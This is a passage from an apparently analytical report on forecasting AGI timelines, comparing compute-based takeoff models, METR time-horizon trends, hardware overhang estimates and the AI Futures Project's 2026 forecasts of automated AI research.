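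| Scenario | Difficulty gap | Growth of effective compute | Length of transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 OOM | 2 OOM a year | 6 months |
| Median | 3.5 OOM | 1.3 OOM a year | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 OOM | 0.5 OOM a year | 16 years |

Effective compute had been growing by about one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, half of it from higher spending. Davidson expected spending's contribution to fall to 0.3 OOM a year during the transition as budgets approached their limits. But he expected AI to double the contributions of cheaper chips, to 0.2 OOM, and better algorithms, to 0.8 OOM, bringing total growth to 1.3 OOM a year. In his median scenario, the time software takes to double in efficiency falls from 2.4 years, five years before full automation, to 0.2 years, one year before it.

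The size of the gap is the most uncertain input. Humans have larger brains than other apes and can do vastly more, which suggests that a modest increase in scale can greatly increase ability. It is also hard to automate a fifth of a job without being able to do most of the rest. Both points favor a small gap. The gap could be large because the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, AI is much better suited to some than others, and certain kinds of AI may be far more expensive to train.

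The slides list several simplifications in the model. It ignores shortages of data and training environments, assumes that companies deploy each new AI immediately, and assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. The first two simplifications make the modeled transition too fast. The model also depends on researchers and compute being able to partly substitute for each other, which the data from AI companies neither confirm nor rule out.

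### Task length if compute growth slows

If AI does not accelerate its own development, a slowdown in compute could delay AGI by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay using METR's time horizon. METR records how long people take to do tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

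The model has two equations. The horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A · C)

Algorithmic efficiency improves with the compute E that researchers spend on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. While E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, and the horizon follows a power law, the two equations combine into

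growth rate of Y = c · growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. Compute has a double effect in this model, because it pays for larger training runs and also for the experiments that improve algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of models, whose members differ in training compute but little in method. On a log scale, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for how well each developer had balanced model size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The team called this evidence limited because it came from only two families and the curve seemed to flatten at the top.

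The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute grows at nearly the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks would be seven years. The delay is longer because models reach a given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

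The delay is sensitive to the assumptions. If returns to compute diminish, as the data suggest they might, one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But the main version assumes there will be no software-only intelligence explosion, so anyone who expects one soon has little reason to accept the seven-year figure.

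Since then, horizons have grown faster than the old trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalled predicting in January that the longest horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's collection contained few tasks that long. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the doubling time as four months.

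A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.75. If that rate were strictly proportional to the growth rate of compute, compute growth would have had to rise from about fivefold a year to about 17-fold. Epoch AI's figures for training compute show no such jump. The proportional rule therefore does not fully explain the faster doubling, although the model uses total research compute, which is harder to observe than the compute of a single training run.

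The post *METR Time Horizons* suggests, much as Ord did, that reinforcement learning gave only a temporary boost, and forecasts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. This explanation would leave the long-run rule intact. The predicted delay has not been tested yet, because the slowdown in OpenAI's projected compute begins only in about 2028.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons may have exaggerated some of the earlier progress as a result,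 but not the growth in 2026, which began at about five hours.

### What happens when the hardware is ready first

Besides affecting when AGI arrives, compute determines how many copies of it can run and how fast. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first AGI will already own enough hardware to run many copies.

For example, suppose a company trains AGI in 100 days with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4 took. The training run uses about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If one copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, the same computers can run almost 60,000 copies. If each copy needs a thousand times as much, because it reasons at length before every action, the computers can run only about 60.

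Hardware overhang, in which computers are fast enough for AGI before anyone has the software, makes these numbers larger. The total power of the AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if the software arrives five years after the hardware could have run it, the same share of new chips will support almost 100 times as many copies as it would have when the hardware first became fast enough. Training the late software may also take less compute than companies already have, so several of them could use it within months.

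Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that if hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level systems will be expensive and few, and their number will grow only as computers improve. If software is the last obstacle, many fast copies can start work at once. Sandberg accordingly titled his blog post *Why early singularities are softer*. Hardware therefore matters even if McCarthy was right that only ideas are missing, because each year of chip production before the discovery would make the change afterwards more abrupt.

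Epoch AI used a simple calculation to estimate the economic effect of AGI. At an assumed 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, computing at the brain's estimated speed costs about $9 an hour. If software did as much useful work per operation as the brain does, the supply of workers could grow as fast as factories could make chips. Reinvesting about 45% of economic output in hardware would then push economic growth above 30% a year, even without cheaper chips or new inventions.

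These figures give the number of digital workers but not the speed of research, which a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit. Digital workers can also be expensive, as the daily AI bills of OpenAI's researchers show.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The same Epoch AI page gave a 47% probability, based mainly on compute, that transformative AI would arrive before 2043. Later forecasters have moved away from biological anchors as direct evidence from AI systems has accumulated. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which still discussed a brain-based estimate of compute alongside other methods. Another method extrapolated AI companies' revenue from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion at the end of 2031.

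An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By August 2026, the group was estimating the effective compute needed for one from METR's time horizons, revenue, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027, and Halstead's was January 2029.

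The uplift method depends little on compute, as a simplified version shows. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that the gain above 1 doubled every five months. He put the uplift for an Automated Coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The calculation doesn't use a FLOP figure, and compute matters only because the trend might not continue if companies stopped adding it.

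In November the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is stricter than this report's definition of AGI.

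The most important evidence for Lifland and colleagues was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. That attributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 to AI, which matches the 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large below 4%.

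They then tried several ways of turning the speed-up into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
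| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three rows are trends in measured or reported progress and leave out further acceleration from automation. The full model includes that feedback and measures progress in effective compute, so it is closer to Davidson's approach. But even in this model, the date changed because of the observed speed-up, not the growth in chips. When the group also required the model to match a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May, its forecast became later.

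Most of the methods rely on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave accelerations from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and including models from all developers gave 1.4-fold. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be only about 1.3-fold. The higher figure might still be right for Anthropic, since METR suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

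METR also looked for causes other than AI and concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the faster progress, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If so, progress sped up without a matching change in training compute, which is a problem for the timing claim. But the evidence for METR's conclusion is among the material Anthropic removed, and the conclusion does not cover the compute needed to run the AI systems that now help with research.

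Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such forecasts rely too heavily on tests with clear answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared an estimate of the longest 80% time horizon, 26.7 hours on 1 September, with data from inside two companies. The estimate was 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's real research tasks and 177 times that for Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

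An 80% horizon can be misleading when tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If a fifth of the tasks researchers assign are impossible or badly described, even a perfect system cannot succeed at more than 80% of them. OpenAI's agents also succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can work for only 12 minutes. Naam's comparison is still good evidence that benchmark horizons do not apply directly to everyday research.

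METR found a similar weakness when it extended its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new collection, which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Much of a Superhuman AI Researcher's work would be choosing good research questions, and the forecast for 2027 assumes that this ability will improve quickly too.

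Forecasters' recent record gives some reason to take short timelines seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, first estimated actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised this to 75%. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%.

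Lifland and Kokotajlo had also expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would delay the later stages of their scenario unless automation made up for it. Whitfill and colleagues expect the same slowdown in compute but exclude such automation, which is why they forecast that AI will become able to complete one-month tasks in the 2030s. The two forecasts differ mainly on whether AI systems doing research can keep improving software as growth in the supply of chips slows.
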